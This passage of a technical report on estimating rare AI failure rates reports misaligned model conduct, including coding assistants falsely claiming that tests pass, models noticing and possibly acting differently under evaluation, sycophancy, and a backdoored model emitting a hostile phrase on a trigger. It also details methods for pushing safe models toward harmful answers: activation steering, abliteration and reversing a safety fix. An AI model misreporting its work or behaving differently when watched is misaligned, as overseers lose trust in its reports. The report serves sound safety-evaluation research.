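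Later results are less reassuring. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them. The figure was 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models and so is not directly comparable. Still, Astra might have behaved differently in some of the simulated tasks because it suspected a test.

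In that simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and Sol received 73. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned being evaluated. This supports the claim that Astra misbehaves less often than Sol, but either model may have recognized an evaluation without saying so. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found even more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

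The situations that make a coding assistant suspect it is being evaluated may also be the ones that matter most. According to a reply to Williams and colleagues' forum summary of their study, models start to talk about being evaluated when tools return errors, in both real and simulated use. A failed test command is one such error, and it might also lead the assistant to make a false claim.

### Using public conversations

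Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They regenerated the final response in about 100,000 conversations with each of five OpenAI models and compared the failure rates with those in production. The correlation was 0.65 across rates spanning four orders of magnitude, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. The WildChat test also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to its production rate.

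In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. WildChat is modestly worse for ordinary chat but much worse for agents. For six categories related to agentic work, including misrepresenting work completion, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, so they hardly resemble a long coding session. Hiding the model's written reasoning from the judge, as an outside auditor usually must, raised the average error on misaligned actions only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

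### When use changes after the test

Even a perfect sample of last month's sessions may not match next month's. Let $D$ be the distribution the developer tested and $D'$ the distribution in later use. If no input becomes more than $B$ times as common, so that $D'(x) \le B\,D(x)$ for every input $x$, then the new residual rate is

$$r' = \sum_x D'(x)\,p(x) \;\le\; B\sum_x D(x)\,p(x) = B\,r.$$

An upper bound of 1 in 1,000 becomes 3 in 1,000 if some inputs may become three times as common. To allow for that in advance and still claim 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 9,000 sessions without the misbehavior instead of 3,000.

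The actual increase can come close to the worst case. In the stratified example, suppose sessions with timeouts grow from 5% to 15% of use, while the mix of sessions within each group stays the same. Then $B$ is 3, and the residual rate rises from about 1.1 to 3.1 in 10,000, a factor of 2.8, because most failures are in the group that grew. If the other group had grown instead, the rate would have fallen.

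In practice, $B$ is usually unknown. A developer can measure how the share of timeouts or of Python projects changes, but a category that doubles may contain one kind of request that becomes 100 times as common. The model's own behavior also changes the inputs, because each prefix includes its earlier replies. If a new version is up to twice as likely to write each of ten earlier replies, the whole prefix could be up to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as common. Williams and colleagues found prefix errors of at most about 2.5 times, which suggests that the effect between similar models is far smaller. They caution that their results do not show robustness to large changes in what a model can do.

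$B$ is infinite if later use includes inputs that had no chance of appearing in the test (a later section returns to these). This applies to any traffic that the developer excluded. Besides the exclusions already described, Williams and colleagues left temporary chats and coding sessions in Codex out of their ChatGPT forecasts, so those forecasts give no bound for either. If a share $\epsilon$ of later use is of an untested kind, and $B$ applies to the rest, the most that the developer can claim is

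$$r' \le (1-\epsilon)\,B\,r + \epsilon.$$

If 1% of sessions use a new, untested feature and nothing else changes, an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate rises to about 11 in 1,000, because every session that uses the feature might fail. The developer can lower the bound only by testing the feature or giving some other reason to think that failures there are rare.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used those failures to build new evaluations before restoring access.

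## Importance sampling for rare responses to a given input

The residual rate averages over many sessions, but when a customer sends in the transcript of a bad session, the developer needs the elicitation probability for that session alone. The input $x$, which is everything up to the assistant's final report, is fixed, and only the model's random choice of tokens varies. If the probability of a false claim is 1 in 10,000, estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million replays.

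Importance sampling can need far fewer responses than sampling directly from the original model. The developer draws responses from a distribution or altered model in which failures are common, called the proposal, then reweights each response to estimate how often the original model fails.

### The identity and its variance

Let $M(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the retrained model writes the response $y$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the probability that the proposal does. The elicitation probability is a sum over all possible responses, and multiplying and dividing each term by $Q$ does not change it:

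$$p(x) = \sum_y M(y \mid x)\,J(x,y) = \sum_y Q(y \mid x)\,\frac{M(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)}\,J(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[w(y)\,J(x,y)],$$

where $w(y) = M(y \mid x)/Q(y \mid x)$ is the weight of the response. The developer draws $n$ responses from the proposal, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by $n$:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\,J(x,y_i).$$

A weight of 0.0005 means the retrained model is 2,000 times less likely than the proposal to write that response. The developer can compute the weight without knowing $p(x)$, because both models give a probability for every token and the weight is the product of the ratios of those probabilities.

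The estimate is correct on average if the proposal gives a positive probability to every failure that the model can produce. Its precision depends on the proposal's failure rate $g$ and on how much the weights of the failures differ. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into these two parts. In the notation used here, the relative standard error is

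$$e = \sqrt{\frac{(1-g) + C}{n\,g}},$$

where $C$ is the variance of the weights among the proposal's failures, divided by the square of their mean.

Suppose the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the proposal fails in 20% of its responses, and every failure has the same weight. Then $C$ is zero, and each failure's weight is 0.0005, since $0.2 \times 0.0005 = 0.0001$. With 500 samples, the developer sees about 100 failures, and the relative standard error is $\sqrt{0.8/100}$, or about 9%. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million replays for the same precision.

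The weights are equal only if the proposal raises the probability of every failing response by the same factor, which real proposals rarely do. Suppose half of the retrained assistant's false claims are blatant (it ran no tests) and half are subtle (it ran only one test file). If 90% of the proposal's false claims are blatant, each subtle one has nine times the weight of a blatant one. $C$ is then about 1.8, and the relative standard error rises from 9% to 16%.

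Effective sample size expresses the same loss as a number of failures:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2},$$

where the sums run over the failures in the sample. It is the number of equally weighted failures that would carry about as much information. With equal weights, 100 failures count as 100. In the example with blatant and subtle claims, they count as about 36.

Long responses make the weights more uneven, because small differences between the two models compound with every token. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The effective sample size is then about 37% of the actual sample size for 100-token responses, but only about 1/22,000 of it for 1,000-token responses. This is a good reason to start the customer's session at the final report rather than the first message.

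### When the proposal misses a form of failure

Suppose that subtle claims make up 90% of the retrained assistant's false claims, and the proposal never produces them. The true probability of a false claim is still 1 in 10,000, but the only false claims in the proposal's samples are blatant ones, whose probability is 1 in 100,000, so the estimate is ten times too low. With 100 blatant claims of equal weight among 500 samples, the calculated standard error is again 9%, and the developer would report a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.2 in 100,000.

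The proposal's coverage, the share of the target model's failures whose forms also appear among the proposal's samples, is only 10% here. The effective sample size is still 100, the same as for the ideal proposal, because its formula uses only the failures that were sampled. Yang and colleagues warn that an estimate of $C$ has the same flaw, since the proposal is least likely to generate the responses that would raise the estimate most.

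A proposal that produces the missing form only very rarely is hardly better. If 1 in 1,000 of its false claims is subtle, the estimate is correct on average, but in about 90% of tests none of the 500 samples contains a subtle claim, and the estimate is ten times too low. In most of the other tests, one subtle claim appears with a weight of 0.45, and the estimate is about nine times too high.

The weights of *all* samples, including the honest responses, should average 1. A much lower average suggests that the proposal is missing some of what the model writes. This check cannot detect that the proposal is missing one form of a rare failure. In the example, the missing claims account for 0.00009 of the model's responses, so the expected average falls only from 1 to 0.99991.

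Drawing some samples from the retrained model does not solve the problem either. If half come from it, no weight can exceed 2, but subtle claims would still appear only once in about 22,000 samples, so a test of 500 samples would miss them about 98% of the time.

A larger set of direct samples can expose a big error. If the probability were 1 in 100,000, then 50,000 direct replays would contain three or more false claims only about 1.4% of the time, compared with about 88% at the true probability of 1 in 10,000. The developer would use 4% of the replays needed for a precise direct estimate, and could also compare the forms of any failures with those in the proposal's samples.

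### Steering a safe model toward harmful answers

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark described earlier. These requests contain no jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards). The table gives their repeated-sampling results for all five instruction-tuned models. An answer counts as harmful if the benchmark's judge scored it at least 0.75 out of 1.

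| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request can change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples.

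To build a proposal, they steer the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. They average the activations over safe examples and over unsafe ones, and use the difference as a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model writes makes harmful answers more likely. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but it also moves the proposal further from the original model and makes the importance weights more uneven.

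Two adjustments keep the proposal closer to the original model. Mixing averages the next-token probabilities of the steered and original models, which ensures that the proposal can write anything the original can. In switching, the steered model writes the opening and the original model writes the rest. Every token after the switch has a ratio of 1, so the weight depends only on the opening. Switching suits failures that depend largely on the first few words, as when a model either refuses or starts to comply. It would help less with a false claim at the end of a long report.

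The developer still has to choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. The ideal proposal would write only failures, each in proportion to its probability under the original model. Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, so Angell and colleagues look for the closest available proposal with the cross-entropy method. They draw responses using randomly chosen settings, then pick the settings $\phi$ that minimize

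$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\,J(x,y_i)\,\log Q_\phi(y_i \mid x).$$

This method favors proposals that give high probability to the failures found so far, especially those with large weights. It cannot correct for a form of failure that none of the random settings produced. The settings are chosen on 10% of the requests and then reused for the rest.

Estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 are enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. They also tested sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, with 20 leading but harmless questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

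The direct estimates are a weak check at the lowest probabilities. If direct sampling finds one harmful answer in 10,000, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also excludes requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers, and these are the majority for Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B. The method is therefore least tested on requests where harmful answers are too rare for direct sampling to measure well, which is where a developer would most need it.

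An estimate for one input can also say little about a similar one. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 requests. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million, while for the most dangerous rewording it was 19%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to exaggerate the difference, but direct sampling supported the high estimates. A low probability for the customer's transcript would not show that the assistant is safe after a slightly different one. (A later section covers forecasts for unseen inputs.)

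### Training a proposal for rarer events

Steering needs examples of the failure, which are hard to collect if it happens once in a billion responses. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem with Iterative Unalignment, which changes the model's weights instead of its activations. They train a small set of added weights to make the failure more likely, guided by a surrogate score. This score is useful even for responses in which the failure does not occur.

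Each of 300 training rounds starts with 128 fresh responses from the current proposal. The round then updates the proposal to increase the surrogate score minus a penalty for moving the next-token probabilities away from the original model's. The penalty grows if the effective sample size falls below a target. After training, the method draws new responses from the proposal and uses ordinary importance weights for the estimate.

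The surrogate can favor some responses that are not failures, since these only waste samples, but it must not neglect any important form of the failure. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data. A surrogate could reward the delete command alone, because every such failure includes one. For the coding assistant, rewarding the exact words "All tests pass" would be risky, because the proposal might stop producing false claims that are worded differently, and the penalty cannot restore them.

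Checking estimates this small is a problem in itself. For an event with a probability of 1 in a billion, a direct estimate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about $10^{11}$ responses. Yang and colleagues therefore used synthetic events, mostly whether a particular token $v$ appears within a response of $L$ tokens. For each response from the original model, they calculated

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} M(v \mid x, y_{<\ell})\,\mathbf{1}[v \notin y_{<\ell}],$$

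where $y_{<\ell}$ is the text before position $\ell$. This adds up the probability of the token at each position until it first appears, and its average is exactly the probability of the event. Every response contributes a small positive number even if the token never appears, so the reference values are precise. No such shortcut exists for an event like "the assistant lied about its tests", which only a judge can recognize in a finished response.

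The experiments covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. The usual accuracy standard was that 95% of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true value. For tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token responses from GPT-2, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 samples on average, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. Direct sampling used about 950 times as much compute as Iterative Unalignment, even with training included. This ratio stayed above 800 at every accuracy level and response length plotted for events this rare.

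The savings were much smaller for events that require three words to appear in a response of ten tokens:

| Words that must appear | Probability | Direct samples | Samples after training | Compute saving, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in order | 1 in 386 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 times |
| "the", "was", "people", in order | 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4 times |
| "the", "was", "village", in order | 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 times |
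| "the", "was", "connect", in order | 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | 1 in 269,000 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 times |

A saving below 1 means direct sampling took less compute. The number of direct samples follows the rule of three, because estimating the failure rate to within a factor of ten mostly requires seeing at least one failure. At this loose standard, training a proposal for the customer's session would probably take more compute than replaying the session 30,000 times. Training one becomes worthwhile if the failure is much rarer or the developer needs a more precise estimate.

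Yang and colleagues measure accuracy by orders of magnitude because the more common squared error can make a bad proposal look good. An estimate of nearly zero has a relative squared error of at most 1, while one that is ten times too high has an error of 81. In one of their tests, the largest apparent improvement over direct sampling in squared error was for the event with the worst estimates, most of which were far too low.

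### Splitting promising partial responses

Other methods keep the original model and spend more samples on partial responses that seem likely to end in failure. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapt a technique that physicists developed in the 1990s to simulate proteins. For example, 100 copies of the coding session might start with a weight of 0.01 each. The model extends them all to a checkpoint, where the test command has failed in 4 copies and succeeded in 96. The algorithm then replaces each group with 50 copies drawn at random from its members and splits the group's total weight equally among them. Each copy with a failed command now has a weight of $0.04/50 = 0.0008$, and each of the others $0.96/50 = 0.0192$. If 5 copies with a failed command and none of the others end in a false claim, the estimate is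 $5 \times 0.0008 = 0.004$.

The estimate is correct on average no matter how the algorithm groups the partial responses, but a bad grouping makes it less precise. Liu and colleagues group early partial responses by the model's activations, because the first few words rarely show whether a response will fail. Later in the response, they switch to a score for the failure itself.

They tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, estimating how often it produces a toxic one. For one prompt, about a million direct samples gave a probability of 1.24 in 100,000. Their two best configurations averaged 1.25 and 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, compared with 1.67 for Angell and colleagues' method. These averages do not establish which method is more accurate, because the direct estimate comes from only about 13 toxic stories and the estimates from individual runs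 varied by more than their average.

Judged by that variation, the best configuration was 2.16 times as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by the failure score alone was only 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling, and random grouping 0.18 times. The same calculation gives about 0.6 for Angell and colleagues' method, whereas they found a 10- to 20-fold saving on larger models. A few very large weights can dominate such figures, and a method that works in one setting may not work in another.

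Liu and colleagues also measured what happens when a proposal lacks coverage. They set up each method to find stories above a high toxicity threshold, then reused the same samples to estimate the probability of exceeding a lower one. Lowering the threshold raised the true probability from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate 58% too low, because its proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The Weighted Ensemble configurations that used activations gave estimates within about 2% of the true probability. A developer who broadens the definition of a false claim should therefore build a new proposal, or at least draw new samples.

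Splitting can still miss failures that start out looking ordinary. In the coding example, there are about half as many copies without a failed command as in direct sampling, and each has about twice the weight. If most false claims come from that group, splitting is less likely than direct sampling to find one.

Multilevel splitting works toward a failure through a series of thresholds on a score. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* writes the probability of reaching the final threshold as a product:

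$$\Pr(s \ge L_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

A probability of 1 in 10,000 can become four steps of 1 in 10 each. At each step, the algorithm discards the samples below the threshold, copies the rest and varies the copies. The paper applies this method to a model's activations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* uses a similar series of increasingly severe events for models whose internals an evaluator cannot see.

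A yes-or-no verdict provides no intermediate thresholds. The ideal score for a partial response would be its probability of ending in failure, but Yang and colleagues point out that before the first token this probability is $p(x)$, so computing the score would solve the original problem. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) tries to learn such scores, called twists, and uses them to keep partial responses in proportion to how often they begin complete responses of the desired kind. Learning twists for a yes-or-no failure requires examples of that failure. In August 2026, Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng proposed a version with adaptive levels. Intermediate levels could help because milder cases are easier to find, but they still require a score that recognizes those cases.

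### Revising a complete response

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* starts from a complete response and changes it repeatedly. At each step, the algorithm cuts the response at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to a score. The sequence of responses is a Markov chain, meaning that each one depends only on the one before. Over many steps, it samples from a distribution proportional to

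$$e^{-\lambda \phi(y)}\,M(y \mid x),$$

where $\phi$ is the score and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the chain favors extreme values. The method runs chains at several values of $\lambda$ and combines the results to recover probabilities under the original model.

The paper tested this on a story model with 8 million parameters to estimate how often it wrote text too difficult for children. When each method generated about 400 million tokens, the chains could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. Some estimates for the rarest texts still changed by nearly 100% when the chains ran twice as long, so they are probably reliable only to an order of magnitude. Many of the most extreme texts repeated one syllable dozens of times, which suggested that a filter using little compute could catch this failure.

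The method needs a score that changes gradually as a response gets closer to failing. Because it makes small edits, a chain can also get stuck near one form of failure. Yang and colleagues tested it on their token events with 1.38 times the compute of their own method. It accurately estimated the probabilities of moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

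### Choosing a method

All these methods need a judge for the finished responses, and a false flag is especially harmful in importance sampling. In the example with 500 samples, honest responses make up 80% of the proposal's output but nearly all of the original model's, so their average weight is about 1.25. One false flag on such a response would typically add $1.25/500 = 0.0025$ to the estimate, 25 times the true probability. The developer should read every flagged response, only about 100 in this example.

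| Method | Access to the model | What it needs besides a judge | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering (Angell and colleagues) | Weights | Safe and unsafe examples; some failures for choosing the settings | Misses forms of failure that steering does not produce |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Weights and gradients | A surrogate that favors every important form of the failure | Can concentrate on a few forms; training may cost more than direct sampling |
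| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Token probabilities | Failures from which to learn the twists | Learns little if failures are too rare to collect |
| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Ability to continue partial responses; activations for the best results | A way to group partial responses by risk | Less efficient than direct sampling if the groups are uninformative |
| Markov chains (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*) | Ability to rewrite the end of a response | A score that rises gradually toward failure | Can get stuck near one form, or never reach a failure |

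No published test covers a long session with tools. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend importance sampling to several turns and to models that reason before answering, but they tested only single answers without reasoning. Several methods also need examples of the failure, which are scarce after a successful fix. The pre-fix model can supply them, and it can also serve as a proposal itself, as the next section discusses.

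## Using the model from before the fix to measure the model after it

After a fix, the developer already has a good candidate for a proposal, because the old model is closely related to the new one and fails more often. The old coding assistant made false claims in 60 of 3,000 sessions. The developer can compute how likely the new model is to write each of those 60 false reports. If retraining made each report 200 times less likely, each has a weight of 0.005, and the estimated residual rate is $60 \times 0.005 / 3000$, or 1 in 10,000. The new model only has to process the 60 old transcripts, and nobody has to run or judge a new session.

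The 60 reports must come from sessions that the developer kept out of training. Otherwise the new version may give those particular reports an unusually low probability, and the estimate will be too low. The developer should again compare only the final reports, not whole sessions.

Sometimes the old version's failures are also too rare to collect. In the secret-token test described at the start of this report, 2,000 rollouts typically showed no failures from either version. The developer then needs a model that fails more often than both.

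### Reversing the fix

The two versions differ by the change that suppressed the failure. The developer can apply this change in reverse, starting from the old version and moving further away from the new one. For a possible next token $u$ after the text $h$, let

$$d(u \mid h) = \log M_{\text{old}}(u \mid h) - \log M_{\text{new}}(u \mid h).$$

This is positive for tokens that retraining made less likely. A single number $\alpha$ then defines a whole family of models:

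$$\log M_\alpha(u \mid h) = \log M_{\text{old}}(u \mid h) + \alpha\, d(u \mid h) - \log Z_\alpha(h),$$

where $Z_\alpha(h)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\alpha$ to $-1$ gives the new version and 0 gives the old one. Values above 0 give amplified models, in which the failure should be more common than in either. Nobody has to train these models. At each token, the software runs both versions on the same text, combines their probabilities and draws the next token from the result.

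Suppose that whether the assistant's report in one session is true depends on a single choice between two words. The old version picks the false word 2% of the time and the new version 0.01% of the time, so retraining divided the odds of a false report by about 204. Raising $\alpha$ by 1 multiplies the odds by the same factor, so the probability of the false word rises from 2% at $\alpha = 0$ to 23% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 81% at $\alpha = 1$.

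Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath introduced this kind of amplification in August 2025, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. They moved in the opposite direction, past the new version, to expose misbehavior that training had introduced. In one test, they trained Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. It then gave harmful answers to an unrelated question about marriage in about 1 in 10,000 rollouts, and amplification raised this to 1 in 30. In another test, they used a model that someone had trained to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The phrase also appeared in 1 in 5,000 responses to ordinary prompts, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50.

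Goodfire presents the method as a way to detect misbehavior and warns that it would overestimate how common the misbehavior is. For example, after 5% of a training stage, OLMo 2 1B refused a harmful request in all 50,000 rollouts, while the amplified model complied 1 time in 25. Even at the end of that stage, the ordinary model complied only 1 time in 100. The amplified rate also depends on $\alpha$, and responses become incoherent if $\alpha$ is too high. No single value suits every model. Aranguri and McGrath used 0.3 for the medical test, 1 for the hostile phrase and 20 for OLMo, whose probabilities had hardly changed so early in training.

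### Extending a line to the safer model

To estimate the fixed model's failure rate from the amplified rates, the developer needs to know how the rate changes with $\alpha$. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (May 2026), found that the logarithm of the rate changes almost linearly with $\alpha$ as long as failures are not too common. They call their method logit path extrapolation (logits are the raw scores from which a model computes token probabilities).

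They tested it on Qwen 3 4B. Their less safe version was an "abliterated" copy, which lacks the internal direction associated with refusing requests. It is not an earlier checkpoint, but it plays the same part as the old version after a fix. For each harmful request, the method has three steps:

1. Start near the safe model and move toward the abliterated copy, 5% of the way at a time. Draw 10 rollouts at each point and stop when at least half of them comply with the request.
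2. Move back toward the safe model, drawing up to 100 rollouts at each point, and stop at the first point where none comply.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the compliance rates from step 2 and extend it to the safe model.

Pernice and Aranguri took requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful prompts, and kept those the safe model never complied with in 100 rollouts. They split these into requests it complied with at least once in 100,000 rollouts and requests it never complied with. They scored each method by how often it gave a higher estimate to a request from the first group than to one from the second. Extrapolation matched direct sampling's score while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts.

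The score measures only how well a method ranks the requests, so it would have been the same if every estimate had been 1,000 times too high. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to picking out the riskier requests and may not hold for estimating a residual rate. The two groups also overlap, because a request with a true compliance rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of showing no compliance in 100,000 rollouts.

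Extrapolation also ranked the requests better than importance sampling did. However, the importance sampling in this comparison drew directly from the abliterated copy, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use to keep a proposal close to the original model.

The stopping rule in step 2 probably biases the line a little. A point with a true rate of 0.3% enters the fit only if at least one of its 100 rollouts complies, in which case its measured rate is 1% or more. This makes the line too flat near the safe model and its estimate there too high.

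### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Reichherzer and colleagues apply the same idea to two checkpoints of one model. At first they also fitted a line by hand, using measurements from four amplified versions of the model in the secret-token test. This took 4,096 rollouts, while the direct counts took about 87 times as many, and the line's estimates were within a factor of about 2.5 of both direct counts. Their full method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), chooses where to measure without using a judge and needs only one of the four measurements.

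*Amplify.* The method builds the family $M_\alpha$ from the original Qwen3-8B and the version they retrained to compare secret tokens safely.

The *locate* step looks for the best $\alpha$, which is high enough to produce plenty of failures but low enough that the log failure rate is still a straight line. ALE draws 128 unjudged rollouts at each of a range of values and measures how far the amplified model has moved from the original, because counting failures would use up judged rollouts. It measures this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log[M_\alpha(y \mid x)/M_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)]$ over the amplified model's responses.

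The divergence is informative about failures because of what would happen if amplification changed only how often the model fails. If $P$ is the failure rate at $\alpha$ and $q$ is the old version's rate, the divergence would then be

$$K = P \log\frac{P}{q} + (1-P)\log\frac{1-P}{1-q}.$$

As $P$ approaches 1, the divergence $K$ levels off at $-\log q$. ALE finds this level, uses it to set $q$, and solves the equation for an approximate $P$ at every other point. The wording of the responses changes too, so these rates are not reliable estimates, but their shape shows roughly where the line is straight. ALE looks for a stretch of three intervals whose slopes differ by at most 10%, and measures at its upper end. In the secret-token test, this was $\alpha = 4.5$, which was also the end of the stretch picked by hand.

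*Estimate.* They drew 1,024 new rollouts at $\alpha = 4.5$, and a parser found 124 failures, a rate of 12.1%. The slope of the line comes from the same 124 failures. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses, so its relative growth is the average relative growth of those probabilities, weighted by how common each response is among the failures. Sampling the failures weights them correctly, so a plain average is enough. For one response $y$, the growth is

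$$G(y) = \sum_t \Big( d(y_t \mid h_t) - \mathbb{E}_{u \sim M_\alpha(\cdot \mid h_t)}\big[d(u \mid h_t)\big] \Big),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $h_t$ is the text before it. The sum is large if the response contains tokens that retraining suppressed more than the alternatives. The software already has all these probabilities from generating the responses.

With $b$ for the average of $G$ over the failures, the estimated rate at any lower value $\beta$ is

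$$\hat P(\beta) = \frac{124}{1024}\, e^{-(4.5-\beta)\,b}.$$

The original model is at $\beta = 0$ and the retrained one at $\beta = -1$, so one set of judged rollouts gives estimates of both rates. For illustration, a slope of 1.5 would give about 1 in 7,000 for the original model and 1 in 32,000 for the retrained one, while a slope of 1.6 would give about 1 in 11,000 and 1 in 55,000. The count of 124 failures has a relative standard error of only about 8%, so most of the uncertainty comes from the slope.

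As a cross-check, ALE also reweights the same 124 failures by importance sampling. This estimate doesn't assume a straight line, but it depends on coverage.

ALE can't show that a fix made the misbehavior more frequent. It gives an extrapolated estimate only when $b$ is positive, and the ratio of the retrained model's extrapolated rate to the original model's is $e^{-b}$, so the retrained model's estimate is always lower. A developer who needs evidence that the fix helped at all should use direct counts or the reweighted estimates, and treat a negative slope as a warning.

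### How close the estimates came

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates. Of these, 29 came from one-line expressions like the secret-token comparison, and 12 came from complete functions in CWEval, a benchmark that tests whether code works and whether it is secure. ALE's extrapolated estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37 of the 41, at rates down to about 1 in 100,000. The median error was a factor of about 1.4 in both groups.

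ALE mainly reduces the number of rollouts that have to be judged. For the one-line expressions, it used about 14,300 judged rollouts, compared with 56,100 for importance sampling with a proposal chosen by Angell and colleagues' cross-entropy method. But ALE's unjudged scan brought its total to 50,200 rollouts, almost as many as importance sampling generated. A developer therefore saves a lot of work if people have to read each response, but very little if a parser can check them.

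Estimates from fewer judged rollouts were often still usable. With 256 judged rollouts at the chosen point, 39 of 49 estimates were within a factor of three, and with 64, 35 were. For the same number of judged rollouts, the median error was a factor of 1.35 using the slope from a single point and 2.11 using a line fitted to four points.

The functions show where each kind of estimate works. In the table, 1 means the estimate matches the direct count, and 0.1 means it is ten times too low. "Earlier" and "later" are two checkpoints from the same retraining, used because the original model failed too often on these tasks to be useful. "Tuned" reweighting uses the cross-entropy method to choose $\alpha$.

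| Task and checkpoint | Direct rate per 100,000 | Extrapolation | Reweighting the same rollouts | Tuned reweighting | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later | 12 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0% |
| YAML loading, later (step 8) | 10 | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 | 0% |
| YAML loading, later (step 9) | 8 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 | 12% |
| Signed tokens, later | 110 | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 | 61% |
| Encryption, earlier | 390 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 90% |
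| Key size, later | 9 | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 94% |
| Search patterns, later | 19 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 | 97% |
| Key size, earlier | 720 | 1.21 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 100% |

Extrapolation came closest for the five of the 12 function rates with coverage of 82% or less, and one of the reweighted estimates came closest for the other seven, which had coverage of 90% or more. Reweighting can be wrong by a factor of 75 when coverage is low. Extrapolation doesn't require observing every form because it uses the total failure rate and its slope. However, it treats a curve as a straight line, which introduces an error that reweighting avoids when coverage is high.

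A developer can't use this rule to choose between them, because measuring coverage requires a collection of the fixed model's failures. A developer with enough of those could estimate the failure rate by counting them.

The two encryption rates show that an extrapolated estimate can be close even when the line used to produce it is wrong. Extrapolation was only 31% too high for the later checkpoint, but it was five times too high for the earlier one, which is closer to the point of measurement. According to the direct counts, the training between these checkpoints cut the failure rate by a factor of about 33, while the extrapolated rates imply a factor of about 125. The later estimate was accurate partly because overestimating this drop offset most of the error at the earlier checkpoint.

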